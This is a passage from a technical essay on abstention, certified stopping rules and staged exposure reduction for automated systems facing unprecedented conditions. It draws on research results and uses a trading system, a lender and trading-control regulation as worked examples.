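A designer can choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee on the selective risk. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do this in *SHIFT-JEV* with a method called Learn-then-Test. The method starts with the strictest candidate threshold, counts the errors among the calibration cases that the system would answer, and uses that count to compute an upper confidence bound on the selective risk. If the bound is below the target, the method moves on to the next, more permissive threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passed, the system abstains on every case.

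To show with 90 per cent confidence that it meets a 2 per cent error target, the lender needs at least 114 answered calibration loans with no errors, or 194 with one. A few ordinary years easily supply that many. But the guarantee depends on the calibration cases and the new ones being exchangeable, and a shock breaks that assumption without changing the calculation. To certify a threshold for the new conditions, the lender would have to grant at least 114 loans under those conditions and wait to see who defaults. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts the designer hasn't seen.

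They measured what happens instead, using language models that pick one option from a list, such as the purpose of a bank customer's message. They tested two small models on nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests per model. The target selective risk was 10 per cent, and a valid guarantee would allow roughly three failures in 27 tests.

| Rule for abstaining | Smaller model: tests above target | Larger model: tests above target |
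|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on the highest option probability | 15 | 5 |
| Certified threshold on a learned uncertainty score | 5 | 3 |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option remains | 14 | 9 |

The learned score also used the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options, which probably helped because the tasks had between two and 77 options. The conformal sets guarantee how often a set contains the right option, not how often a single answer is right. On two of the tasks, the smaller model was wrong 30 to 60 per cent of the time even on the 5 per cent of decisions it was most confident about, so no threshold could have met the target and kept many of its answers.

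The full SHIFT-JEV system never exceeded a stricter target of 5 per cent, but it did so by abstaining on every shifted case with the smaller model and on nearly all of them with the larger one. In five of the six runs, it also abstained on all the ordinary cases.

SafePredict, a method by Kocak and colleagues, keeps the long-run error rate on accepted forecasts at or below a target $\varepsilon$ without any assumption about the data, which an adversary may even pick. It accepts each forecast of an existing model with some probability and otherwise refuses it. After each outcome, it multiplies the odds of accepting the next forecast by $e^{\eta\varepsilon}$ if the last forecast was correct and by $e^{-\eta(1-\varepsilon)}$ if it was wrong, where $\eta$ is a learning rate. If the model's own error rate is below the target, the method refuses only a finite number of times.

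SafePredict's long-run guarantee is of little use in a sudden shock. Suppose the target error rate is 10 per cent, the learning rate is 0.1 and the model has been wrong 5 per cent of the time. Starting from even, the odds of accepting a forecast reach about 150 to one after 1,000 forecasts. Only after 56 wrong forecasts in a row would they return to even. An adaptive version keeps the probability of accepting within set limits, and with an upper limit of 90 per cent, 25 wrong forecasts in a row would be enough. SafePredict also has to learn whether the forecasts it refused were right, which is possible for a trading system but not for a lender.

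### Rejecting cases under any shift in the inputs

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues asked what guarantees are possible for a classifier when new inputs may differ from old ones in any way. Their method, described in *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), uses labelled past cases and an unlabelled sample of new ones. It aims to make few errors on the new cases it answers and to refuse few cases that resemble the past ones. The theory sets no limit on how many new cases the method refuses. It also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, so it covers any change in the distribution of inputs (covariate shift) but not changes in the correct answers (concept shift).

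The Rejectron algorithm looks for rules that agree on the past cases but disagree on the new ones. Suppose no past borrower had debts between 40 and 45 per cent of income. A rule that rejects applicants above 40 per cent and one that rejects them above 45 per cent then fit the record equally well. They give different answers for an applicant at 43 per cent, so the system abstains. With a flexible enough set of rules, some pair will disagree about almost any input outside the record, and abstaining on every disagreement could leave very little to answer. The algorithm needs the sample of new cases to limit these abstentions.

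Goel and colleagues extend this to sequences of actions, where one mistake can lead to situations that would otherwise never have come up. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, imitates an expert. It gets recordings of the situations the expert met in the old environment and the actions the expert took. From the new environment it gets recordings of the situations alone. Dashcam footage from an unfamiliar city, for example, shows what drivers saw but not how they turned the wheel. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and the basic version of the algorithm has four steps:

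1. Keep every candidate policy that matches the expert's action at every step of the old recordings.
2. Pick any one of these as the base policy, which will do the acting.
3. Use the new recordings to choose a small set of the remaining policies as *validators*.
4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first situation in which any validator would act differently.

The basic version assumes that the expert's own policy is among those that survive the first step, but nobody knows which one it is. On nearly all the new recordings, the validators therefore have to force a stop before the base policy departs from even one surviving policy.

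A small set of validators is enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose 20 surviving policies are drawn at random in the same way, with one as the challenger and the other 19 as validators. On any recording, the challenger is equally likely to take any place in the order in which the 20 first disagree with the base policy, so the chance that it disagrees before all the others is at most 1 in 20. By a theorem from game theory, validators can be drawn so that this bound holds whichever surviving policy is the challenger, including the expert's. On average, 19 validators then stop too late on at most 5 per cent of the recordings, however long the sequences are and however many policies there were. The algorithm draws several such sets and combines them so that the result holds with high probability, not just on average.

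Running Rejectron separately at each step would also work, but the number of recordings it needs grows with the square of the number of steps.

The theorem guarantees two things. Let $m$ be the number of old recordings, $n$ the number of new ones, $C$ the largest possible cost of a whole sequence and $\eta$ a tolerance that the designer sets. Leaving out a small term for imperfect computation, the bounds are

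$$\text{stopping rate in the old environment}\le\frac{2Z}{m}$$

$$\text{extra cost before stopping in the new one}\le C\left(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\right)$$

The extra cost is measured against what the expert would have incurred before the same stopping rule halted it. $Z$ is roughly the number of validators times the logarithm of the number of candidate policies.

Suppose there are a million candidate policies, the tolerance is 10 per cent and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence. The algorithm then uses up to 140 validators and $Z$ is about 1,950. Guaranteeing a stopping rate of at most 5 per cent in the old environment takes about 78,000 recordings. With another 78,000 from the new environment, the bound on the extra cost is about a quarter of the largest possible cost. If each recording covers one trading day, collecting 78,000 takes about 310 years. These are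 worst-case bounds, so a real system may need far fewer recordings.

Goel and colleagues tried the idea on a lunar-landing game, with only 30 recordings from each of two environments. The old one had no wind, and the new one had a steady wind and a stronger initial push. Because the expert's actions were partly random, they used a version that adds up small differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total passes a limit. With a suitable limit and three validators, the system almost never stopped in calm conditions but often did in the wind. When it stopped, an expert tuned for the windy environment took over. The researchers chose the validators by a simpler method than the one in the theorem, so the guarantee doesn't cover this experiment.

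### Whether the guarantees fit a sudden shock

SeqRejectron needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, and on day C of the running example there are none. A small investor can partly get around this because its trades hardly move prices, so the public price record would look the same whoever was trading. But the situation also includes the investor's holdings, and the price record doesn't contain an expert's holdings. Much of the damage may also have happened before enough days of data accumulate.

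The second bound covers costs only up to the stop, so a policy that stops immediately satisfies it. If the trading system stops at the start of day C while holding 80 units, it can lose money on all 80 for weeks without violating the guarantee. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over at the stop and every later cost counts. That version rules out handing over a position that is beyond rescue, but it requires an expert who is ready at that moment and knows what to do.

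The theorem also doesn't limit how often the system stops in the new environment. Goel and colleagues give a separate bound for this, which includes the total variation distance between the expert's sequences in the two environments. This distance is 0 if the sequences have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap, in which case the bound is above 100 per cent and useless. Stopping on day C may well be right, but the theory would also allow the system to stop on every day of the following year, including days it could have handled.

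The system may not stop when the link between what it observes and what follows changes. Suppose that rising volume on ordinary days now precedes falls instead of rises. Every validator matches the expert's old behaviour, so they all agree with the base policy on the outdated action and the system does not stop. An extension allows the expert to behave differently in the new environment, but its bounds grow with the square root of the mismatch. A mismatch on 1 per cent of sequences can therefore add about 10 percentage points to each bound, ignoring constant factors.

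The method seems better suited to planned changes. A company that intends to send its cars to a new city can collect footage for months beforehand and keep a human driver in each car.

### Treatment choices and hostile inputs

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses disagreement between policies, but its method learns from the results of past decisions rather than from an expert. The method decides which patients should get a treatment. It uses half of the records to find the policy that would have done best and all those that would have done almost as well. Each of the near-best policies then abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one. The method then uses the other half to pick the abstaining policy with the best results, where each abstention earns the value of a random choice plus a small bonus.

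The bonus makes it worthwhile to abstain on close decisions, which take the most data to get right. As a result, the bound on the shortfall against the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 times as many patients, it falls by a factor of about 100 instead of 10. But the bound is also inversely proportional to the bonus, so a tiny bonus can cancel the advantage unless there are very many records.

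This method is for ambiguous cases. It assumes that the records and the future patients come from the same distribution, and that every kind of patient had a reasonable chance of getting either option. If a new kind of patient arrives anyway, nothing in the procedure favours abstaining. The last step compares policies by their results on past patients, and those results don't depend on whether a policy abstains on kinds of patients missing from the records. Sawarni and colleagues describe abstention as a hedge against small shifts.

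*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studies a model in which ordinary cases arrive at random from a fixed distribution that the system doesn't know, and an adversary can insert any number of strange cases. The system is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on ordinary cases, but not for abstaining on inserted ones.

This fits the purpose of a stopping rule better than a fixed penalty per abstention does. If half of 10,000 applications are unlike anything in the record, the lender's reviews cost a million, and Chow's rule counts all of that as a loss. Yu and Blanchard would count none of it, though a real lender would still have to pay the reviewers.

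They prove that some needless abstentions are unavoidable. For 10,000 cases, any method that keeps the expected number of errors below three must, against some adversary, abstain needlessly at least 50 times, and one that keeps it below 0.3 must do so at least 500 times. With their algorithm, AbstainBoost, the shares of errors and needless abstentions both shrink toward zero as the stream grows, but the bounds are informative only for very long streams. If one tunes the algorithm to treat both kinds of mistake alike and ignores the bounds' unspecified constants, the bound on needless abstentions exceeds the number of cases until there are hundreds of millions of cases.

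A variant that receives the outcome only after giving an answer, as the lender does, has nearly the same guarantees. All these results assume that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same even for the inserted cases, so an adversary may send the lender any applicant but may not change whether that applicant would repay.

### Combining signals without examples of novelty

By this point the trading system has several signals: distance to the nearest past days, total weight, effective sample size and recent errors. Combining them by training a model to predict mistakes would require examples of mistakes in novel conditions, and none exist yet for the next shock.

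Designers can use other shifts as a substitute, but what the model learns from them may not hold for a new one. Saeed and colleagues trained their risk score on ordinary cases and two datasets that stood in for shifted ones. Adding distance from the training data to the score made performance worse. Across three target levels, the number of tests above target rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. They suggest that the score had learned to treat distant inputs as likely errors, which was true of some later shifts but not others. Doku got a similar result with classifiers trained to recognise cases on which a model makes large errors. Their accuracy score fell from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on shifted data, where 0.5 is chance.

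The alternative is to give each signal its own limit and abstain if any signal crosses its limit. This avoids having to learn a weight for each signal, and adding a signal can make the system more cautious but never less. With an average, adding a signal can make the system less cautious. Suppose the system expresses each signal as a percentile of past days, with 100 as the most alarming. On day C, distance is at 100, but the effective sample size of 1,000 is higher than on any real day, which puts that signal at 0. Their average is 50, the same as on a typical day, while the maximum is 100.

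Each additional limit brings more false alarms. If four independent signals each cross their limits on 1 per cent of ordinary days, the system abstains on 3.9 per cent of those days, or about ten trading days a year. Setting each limit so that its signal crosses it on only 0.25 per cent of ordinary days keeps the total at or below 1 per cent, even if the signals are related. But limits that extreme are hard to estimate, so it's easier to set a single limit on the highest of the four signals' percentiles. The designer finds this maximum for every past day and sets the limit at the 99th percentile of the maxima. This requires only data from ordinary days, and it allows for signals that tend to rise together.

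Percentiles compare today with the archive, so they can't show whether the archive holds enough evidence for the decision. Limits on the amount of evidence should therefore be based on the decision, as with the 149 clean precedents for the 2 per cent loan threshold. The system can then apply Chow's rule to the cases that pass every limit, using the upper end of the confidence interval for $p$.

Some experimental evidence supports taking the most cautious signal. Saeed and colleagues computed one threshold from ordinary data and another from the stand-in shifts, then applied the stricter of the two to every case. Under this rule, the fewest tests exceeded the 10 per cent target, three of 27 for the smaller model and two for the larger. The rule also lowered the larger model's answer rate on shifted data from 60.1 to 52.7 per cent. The researchers noticed the rule only after seeing the results,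 so they present it as a finding for others to confirm.

When recent errors cross their limit, the response has to cover the whole class of decisions, not just the one case, because every forecast of the same kind is in doubt, as every feverish patient's score was in Michigan.

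## Reducing exposure before a full stop

A system can respond to a warning signal in stages before it halts. A trading system, for example, can first stop taking new risk, then cut the size of its position, shorten its commitments or hedge, and close the position only as a last step. These steps run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though a severe signal can justify skipping some.

Refusing new risk costs only the profit on trades that the system doesn't make, and the system can resume buying the next day. The rule must block only orders that would increase total exposure, because a rule that blocks every order also blocks the sale of a position that has become too large. In the running example, the system still holds its existing 80 units after it refuses new risk.

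The next step is to sell part of the position. A lender has fewer options here, because it can lower the limits on unused credit cards but can't take back money it has already lent.

A lender can still shorten its new commitments, for example by offering a six-month loan instead of a five-year one. The trading system can hold positions for one day instead of twenty, which also gives its error monitor outcomes sooner. A car can similarly slow down. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at half the speed the car needs a quarter of the distance to stop once the brakes are on.

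A hedge is a second position that should gain when the first one loses. It helps when selling is slow, but it often relies on a past correlation continuing. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) measures the correlation between US shares and bonds over rolling half-year windows from 2003 to 2026. The average was about −0.11, so bonds usually offset some of the losses on shares. In 2022, as interest rates rose, both fell and the correlation reached +0.52. Hedging shares by selling futures on the same index avoids most of this problem.

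Closing the position removes the market risk at the price of the full exit cost, and whatever remains is the fallback state.

Some decisions, such as whether to operate on a patient, can't be scaled down. For these, the milder alternative to a full stop is usually to fall back on an established default. Sawarni and colleagues link abstention to methods that aim to improve on an existing baseline policy with high probability. Some of these methods return to the baseline where confidence in the new policy is low. However, the baseline may have no better record than the new policy in unprecedented conditions.

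### Three formulas for how much to hold

Suppose the expected gain for the next day is 0.10 per cent on both day A and day B, so they differ only in how uncertain that gain is. As before, returns have a standard deviation of 1 per cent after days like A and 3 per cent after days like B, and the effective sample sizes are 521 for A and 11 for B.

The first formula tests whether the evidence supports a new position. It takes the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound on the average gain:

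$$L=m-1.645\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_e}}$$

Here $m$ is the expected gain, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n_e$ the effective sample size. The bound $L$ is about +0.03 per cent on day A and −1.4 per cent on day B, so the system may buy only on day A. A stricter designer can also scale the purchase with the bound, holding $h=h_0\max(0,L)/m$, where $h_0$ is the normal holding. With a normal holding of 80 units, the system would hold only 22 on day A.

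Day B would need an effective sample size of about 2,400 to pass, so in practice this test rules out new positions in a crisis. Failing the test is a weaker reason to sell existing positions, because the best estimate is still a small gain and selling costs money.

For the existing position, the system can scale its holding by volatility:

$$h=h_0\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}\right)$$

With a normal holding of 80 units and a normal volatility $\sigma_0$ of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 27 units on day B. The standard deviation of the daily profit or loss is then 0.8 units of value, the same as on day A. The cap of 1 prevents the system from raising its holding above normal when markets are unusually calm. Without the cap, the system would be most exposed when a shock hits a calm market.

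Some investors divide by the variance instead, which would cut the 80 units to 9. The right choice depends on how expected returns change with volatility. An investor who weighs average return against variance should hold an amount proportional to $m/\sigma^2$. If volatility triples and the expected return stays the same, the best holding falls to a ninth. If the expected return also triples, the best holding falls to a third, and if the expected return rises ninefold, the best holding doesn't change.

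The third formula limits the worst loss. If $B$ is the largest tolerable loss and $\ell$ is the worst fall that the system should survive, it can hold at most

$$h=\frac{B}{\ell}$$

A designer can estimate $\ell$ from value at risk or from *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the days when losses exceed the value at risk. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, note that value at risk does not measure how large the losses are on those days, and that international banking rules now emphasise expected shortfall at the 2.5 per cent level. If returns follow a bell curve, expected shortfall at that level is about 2.3 standard deviations, or 7 per cent on day B. With a tolerable loss of 10 units of value, the limit would be 143 units, which is more than the system may hold. But if selling could take five days and daily returns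 are independent, expected shortfall over the whole period is about 15.7 per cent and the limit is 64 units.

| Rule | Day A | Day B |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases | Allowed | Refused |
| New position sized by lower bound | 22 | 0 |
| Existing position scaled by volatility | 80 | 27 |
| Existing position scaled by variance | 80 | 9 |
| Limit from worst loss over five days | 100 (the maximum) | 64 |

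Worst-case figures depend heavily on the forecasting method. Taylor and Wang used 90 methods to produce forecasts for London's FTSE 100 index over 3,600 days, and the forecasts differed substantially. Combining six deliberately diverse methods gave more accurate forecasts than combining the large pool.

None of these formulas reacts if the link has changed on a day like A. The count of wrong forecasts described earlier does, and a graded response can use both of its alarm levels, 6 and 12. Halving the holding at 6 and closing the position at 12 reduces the loss before closing from about 10 per cent of the position to about 7. But in normal conditions the system would halve its holding needlessly about twice a year.

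### Selling or holding on day C

On day C the system has no usable estimate of the expected gain, the volatility or the worst fall. It holds 80 units, and its owner can tolerate a loss of 10. If it keeps everything, a fall of 12.5 per cent would reach that limit. Selling everything at an exit cost of 2 per cent would lose 1.6 for certain.

Holding turns out better if the index falls by less than 2 per cent, and selling turns out better if it falls further. Nobody can put a reliable probability on either outcome. The owner can still decide which fall the system must survive:

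| Units sold | Exit cost | Units kept | Further fall that brings the total loss to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 40 | 23% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 20 | 44% |
| 80 | 1.6 | 0 | None |

The system can keep about 36 units and still survive a fall of 25 per cent. This calculation uses only an exit cost and two limits that the owner can set in advance, so it needs no forecast.

The exit cost is uncertain too, and it can jump if market makers, the firms normally ready to buy, withdraw. At an exit cost above 12.5 per cent, selling all 80 units would itself lose more than 10. The sell order therefore needs a minimum price. If the market is already below that price, the order fails and the system keeps its position, so the owner has to decide in advance whether a ruinous sale would be better than no sale.

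### Restoring exposure without flickering

A system that cuts exposure also needs a rule for restoring it, and using the same threshold for both can be expensive. Suppose the system holds 80 units when estimated volatility is below 2 per cent and 27 when it is above. If the estimate moves back and forth between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, the system trades 53 units at each crossing. At a trading cost of 0.5 per cent, ten crossings cost about 2.7, more than closing the whole position on day C. The system also tends to sell low, because volatility estimates usually jump after prices fall. If the index rebounds by 3 per cent before the system buys the 53 units back, it misses a gain of 1.6.

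Separate thresholds for cutting and restoring exposure reduce this switching. The system could cut exposure when volatility rises above 2 per cent and restore it only when volatility falls below 1.5 per cent. A minimum waiting time before any increase, such as ten trading days, prevents a quick reversal. Cuts shouldn't have a waiting time, because a delay leaves the system exposed when the danger may be greatest. The system can also ignore changes of a few units.

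One strategy in *Dynamic Tracking Error* switches between three levels of risk according to a smoothed version of the VIX, an index of the US stock market volatility implied by option prices. The 10 per cent of days with the largest changes accounted for 80 per cent of the strategy's yearly trading, and these days clustered around the times when the index crossed a threshold. For a strategy with a constant risk target, the share was 52 per cent.

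Waiting too long also has a cost. The same study compares four policies on US data from the end of 2003 to February 2026:

| Policy | Compound return per year | Worst one-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix of 70% shares and 30% bonds | 8.89% | 38% |
| Cut shares to 30% after a 20% loss and never restore them | 5.59% | 30% |
| Floor rule | 10.48% | 38% |
| Floor rule with faster restoration as the VIX falls | 11.2% | 38% |

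Over 22 years, the policy that never restored its allocation to shares ended with about half as much money as the fixed mix. In 2008–09 and 2020, cutting shares from 70 to 30 per cent at the bottom of the market lowered the return over the following year by 25 to 30 percentage points. In 2022 it lowered the return by less than nine points, because the recovery was slower. No single waiting time would have suited all three episodes.

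The floor rule recalculates the worst-case limit as losses use up the tolerable amount, a method known as *constant-proportion portfolio insurance*. In the running example, a tolerable loss of 10 and a worst fall of 12.5 per cent allow a holding of 80 units. If the index falls by 5 per cent, the system loses 4. The remaining 6 allows a holding of 48, so the system sells 28 of its remaining 76. Later profits rebuild the tolerable amount, and exposure rises with it. A sudden fall of more than 12.5 per cent causes a loss larger than the tolerable amount before the system can trade. If the tolerable amount reaches zero, the system holds nothing and can't make the profits needed to rebuild it. The tested version partly avoids this problem by setting its floor below the highest value of the past year, so the floor can fall once that high is more than a year old.

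The floor rule's extra return came mostly from holding about 97 per cent in shares on average, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero when the study reshuffled the order of past quarters. The version with faster restoration still beat the fixed mix by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year. But the study had chosen that version's settings to fit the recoveries after 2008 and 2020, and the reshuffled histories contained those recoveries.

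### Whether scaling by volatility works

The best-known evidence for volatility scaling comes from Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*. Each month, their rule sets exposure to

$$\frac{c}{\hat\sigma^2_{t}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_t$ is the variance of daily returns in the previous month and $c$ is a constant that gives the strategy the same overall volatility as buying and holding. On the US market from 1926 to 2015, the rule earned 4.9 per cent a year more than its average exposure to the market would explain, and it raised the Sharpe ratio by 25 per cent. In autumn 2008 it left the market almost completely and returned only as volatility fell. Its worst losses came mostly in calm periods, when it held more than usual.

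The rule works if high volatility doesn't bring proportionally higher returns. Moreira and Muir found little relation between one month's volatility and the next month's average return, which favours dividing exposure by the variance. By contrast, *Dynamic Tracking Error* reports that from 1990 to 2026 shares returned an annualised 23.4 per cent in the month after days in the highest fifth of VIX readings, against 10.6 per cent after days in the lowest fifth. Return per unit of risk was almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.92, which would favour dividing by volatility. The difference in returns is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.6 to +25.8 percentage points.

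*On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios* (Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule on 103 share-trading strategies. Scaling raised the Sharpe ratio in 53 cases and lowered it in 50. Only eight of the improvements were statistically significant, mostly in strategies that buy recent winners and sell recent losers. The paper did confirm that most scaled strategies earned a positive excess return by Moreira and Muir's measure. But to benefit from that return, an investor has to combine the scaled and unscaled versions in proportions that depend on the full history. With proportions estimated from past data alone, the combination did worse than the original strategy in 72 of the 103 cases, after allowing for risk. For the market as a whole, the combination's Sharpe ratio was 0.42, against 0.46 without scaling.

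Trading costs are another objection. Barroso and Detzel (2021), in *Do limits to arbitrage explain the benefits of volatility-managed portfolios?*, found that costs generally eliminated the gains for strategies other than holding the market, while the gains for the market survived. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2024), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, replied with a portfolio that combines nine strategies and changes their proportions with market volatility. After costs, and on data not used to fit it, its Sharpe ratio was 13 per cent higher than that of a combination without this adjustment. Part of the advantage came from trades in different strategies cancelling out, which saves costs but isn't possible for a system that holds only one index.

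The results also depend on the period. *Dynamic Tracking Error* repeats Moreira and Muir's test on US shares from 2000 to January 2026 and finds that scaling raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.335 to 0.407. When the test starts in 2003, scaling raised the ratio only from 0.471 to 0.488, because most of the gain came from the long decline after the dot-com boom. *Flexible variational approximations for stochastic volatility-managed portfolios* (2022) likewise finds that the gains from standard methods swing between positive and negative and seem concentrated in a few periods.

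The evidence that volatility scaling reduces losses is stronger than the evidence that it raises returns per unit of risk. In *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026), scaling left the Sharpe ratio of a share portfolio at 0.73 but reduced its worst loss from 28 to 18 per cent and its average annual return from 10.9 to 9.3 per cent. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) finds that portfolios with a volatility target of 7 per cent had smoother paths through 2008 and 2020 but required much more trading. For a system meant to survive unfamiliar conditions, a smaller loss may be worth the lower return. But all of these rules rely on recent volatility, so they can't protect against the first day of a shock.

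### Abstaining from individual trades

Volatility scaling changes the size of every trade. A system can also skip the trades it is least sure about. Chalkidis and Savani (2021) tested this in *Trading via Selective Classification*, using half-hourly data on gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium futures from February 2011 to May 2019. Models predicted whether the price would rise or fall in the next half hour, and the system bought or sold accordingly. When the model's highest predicted probability was below a threshold, the system held nothing.

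They used four types of model with four sets of inputs, and tested each of the 16 combinations on data from after its training period. The systems answered 37 to 63 per cent of the time. Abstaining raised accuracy in every case, but only slightly. The best result was 56.5 per cent, up from 53.7.

Trading costs offset some of this advantage. Chalkidis and Savani charged 0.3 ticks per contract traded. A tick is the smallest price step on the exchange. At that cost, abstaining improved the Sharpe ratio in 13 of the 16 cases and worsened it in the other three. Seven of the abstaining systems made money, compared with two of those that always traded. In a second version, where the models could also predict that the price would hardly move, abstaining helped in all 16 cases, but only four of the systems made money.

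Most gaps between predictions lasted between 30 minutes and two and a half hours, so these systems often left the market and soon returned. Leaving a long position and re-entering it means paying for two trades that a system would avoid by staying long. The short gaps also suggest that the threshold mostly filtered out ambiguous half-hours, so the test provides little evidence about conditions without precedent.

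### When many firms cut at once

These tests assume that the system's own sales don't affect the price much. That is reasonable for one small investor, but not when many firms in the market follow similar rules.

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, studied eight of the largest US banks and securities firms. They found that the firms kept their value at risk roughly constant relative to their *equity*, the part of their assets not financed by debt, even at the height of the 2008 crisis. If value at risk equals equity, then

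$$\frac{A}{E}=\frac{1}{v}$$

where $A$ is the firm's assets, $E$ its equity and $v$ its value at risk per dollar of assets. This is the same rule as $h=B/\ell$, with equity as the tolerable loss.

Suppose a bank has equity of 10 and $v$ is 5 per cent, so it can hold assets of 200. Prices then fall by only 2 per cent, but $v$ doubles. The bank loses 4, its equity drops to 6 and the rule now allows assets of only 60, so it has to sell 136 of its remaining 196.

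Those sales push prices down further, which reduces other firms' equity and raises their measured risk. If each round of selling triggers another round 60 per cent as large, total sales come to two and a half times the first round. If each round triggers a larger one, selling continues until the firms run out of assets to sell or new buyers arrive. Together the firms' rules amplify the fall in prices, even if each rule is sensible on its own. Banks that follow such rules also withdraw credit when borrowers have the fewest alternatives.

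Some standard models of investment predict the opposite, because high expected returns after a crash should attract investors willing to borrow more. Adrian and Shin explain the banks' behaviour with a model in which creditors limit borrowing to keep the probability of failure fixed. Their evidence comes from a few heavily indebted firms, largely during one crisis, so it doesn't show how much selling by investors without debt would move prices. In the earlier *Liquidity and Leverage*, Adrian and Shin (2007) found that changes in securities dealers' short-term borrowing helped to forecast changes in the VIX, which suggests that such adjustments matter for the wider market.

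A designer should therefore treat the 2 per cent exit cost on day C as optimistic if many others use similar signals. Selling in small steps at an earlier warning, or normally holding less, makes the system less dependent on that figure. If it holds 40 units instead of 80, the index has to fall by 25 per cent before the loss reaches 10, so the system may not have to sell on day C.

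## Halting, handing over and restarting

If reducing exposure isn't enough, the system has to halt. A designer should settle all six parts of a halt in advance, because there is little time to do so during a shock. The table gives one possible plan for the running example's trading system, which holds 80 units when day C arrives and whose owner can tolerate a loss of 10.

| Part | Choice for the trading system |
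|---|---|
| Trigger | Novelty score above its limit, or a loss of 5 units of value in one day |
| Authority to stop | A separate risk program, or any trader on duty |
| Existing commitments | Cancel unfilled orders to buy, keep orders that reduce exposure |
| Fallback state | 36 units, which can survive a further fall of 25 per cent |
| Who takes over | A named trader, with a deputy |
| Restart | A test agreed beforehand, and a signature from someone who doesn't run the strategy |

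These choices depend on one another. If moving to the fallback state costs little, the trigger can be sensitive, because a false halt does little harm. If the move costs 2 per cent of everything sold, the trigger has to be more selective.

### Keeping the stop separate from the model

Suppose a trading system sells everything whenever its three-state classifier labels the market a bear market. On a day more volatile than any in its historical data, the classifier may assign a high probability to a bull market, and the stop then fails for the same reason as the forecast. A loss limit calculated from the broker's account statement doesn't depend on the classifier.

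Suppose a trading model fails in one market shock in ten, and a separate stop fails in one in ten for unrelated reasons. Both will fail together in about one shock in 100, compared with one in ten if the stop relies on the model's output. The reasons are rarely quite unrelated, though. If a price feed freezes, two programs that read it will both treat the market as calm. A separate stop therefore needs its own data and its own connection to the exchange, and the person in charge of it shouldn't need permission from the people who profit from the strategy.

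Simple limits also miss some failures. A system can lose money slowly for months without crossing a daily loss limit, so the novelty score and the count of wrong forecasts are still useful as triggers for a halt. Neither should be able to block a halt that a limit has triggered.

### Where a system can come to rest

A fallback state is safe if it stays acceptable, with nobody making decisions, until a person has had time to arrive and understand the situation. A car in a parking space easily meets this standard, but one stopped in a motorway lane may not stay safe for even a minute.

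Cancelling an order usually passes too, since a cancelled order can't lose money. The exception is an order that would reduce exposure. Suppose the trading system has bought 80 units and has an open order to sell 40 units of futures as a hedge. Cancelling every open order would leave all 80 units exposed, so the plan in the table keeps orders that reduce exposure.

Other systems have no resting state. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so an autopilot can only pass control to the pilots or to a simpler mode, and whichever takes over has to fly the aircraft until it lands. A bank that has sold options must keep adjusting its hedge as prices move. If its hedging program stops at noon, a hedge that was the right size then may be much too small by the close.

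A patient under treatment is in a similar position, because stopping a drug is itself a medical decision. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G pump adjusts insulin doses to glucose readings. If the readings become unreliable, it delivers insulin at a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, then switches to a rate the patient's doctor chose beforehand. Neither rate is ideal, but both are less dangerous than no insulin or a dose based on a wrong reading.

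### Trading limits and kill functions

The SEC, the US market regulator, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers, and requires them to have controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must manage these controls itself, so a customer's algorithm can't switch them off.

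Limits on order size and limits on total holdings catch different faults. Suppose a trading system holds 80 units when an error makes it buy 10 more every second. A maximum order size of 10 lets every order through, but a maximum holding of 100 blocks the third. The order limit can also slow down an exit, since selling 44 units takes five orders.

Firms test these controls periodically and their chief executives certify them each year, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator.

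The rule concentrates on orders before they reach the market, while EU law also covers orders already there. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2017), has clarified that a firm doesn't need a single button connected to all its systems, as long as it can cancel all the orders in an emergency.

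RTS 6 also requires the system to shut off automatically after it executes a strategy repeatedly a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. This trigger only counts actions, so it works even if both the model and the market data are wrong.

A kill function cancels outstanding orders but not completed trades. If the trading system already holds its 80 units, a 10 per cent fall loses 8 whether or not someone presses the button. RTS 6 separately requires firms to have continuity plans with other ways to manage their outstanding orders and positions. It leaves the content of those plans largely to the firm, which still faces the difficult choice between selling and holding.

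None of these controls would notice outdated forecasts on days like A, because holding 80 units breaks no order limit.

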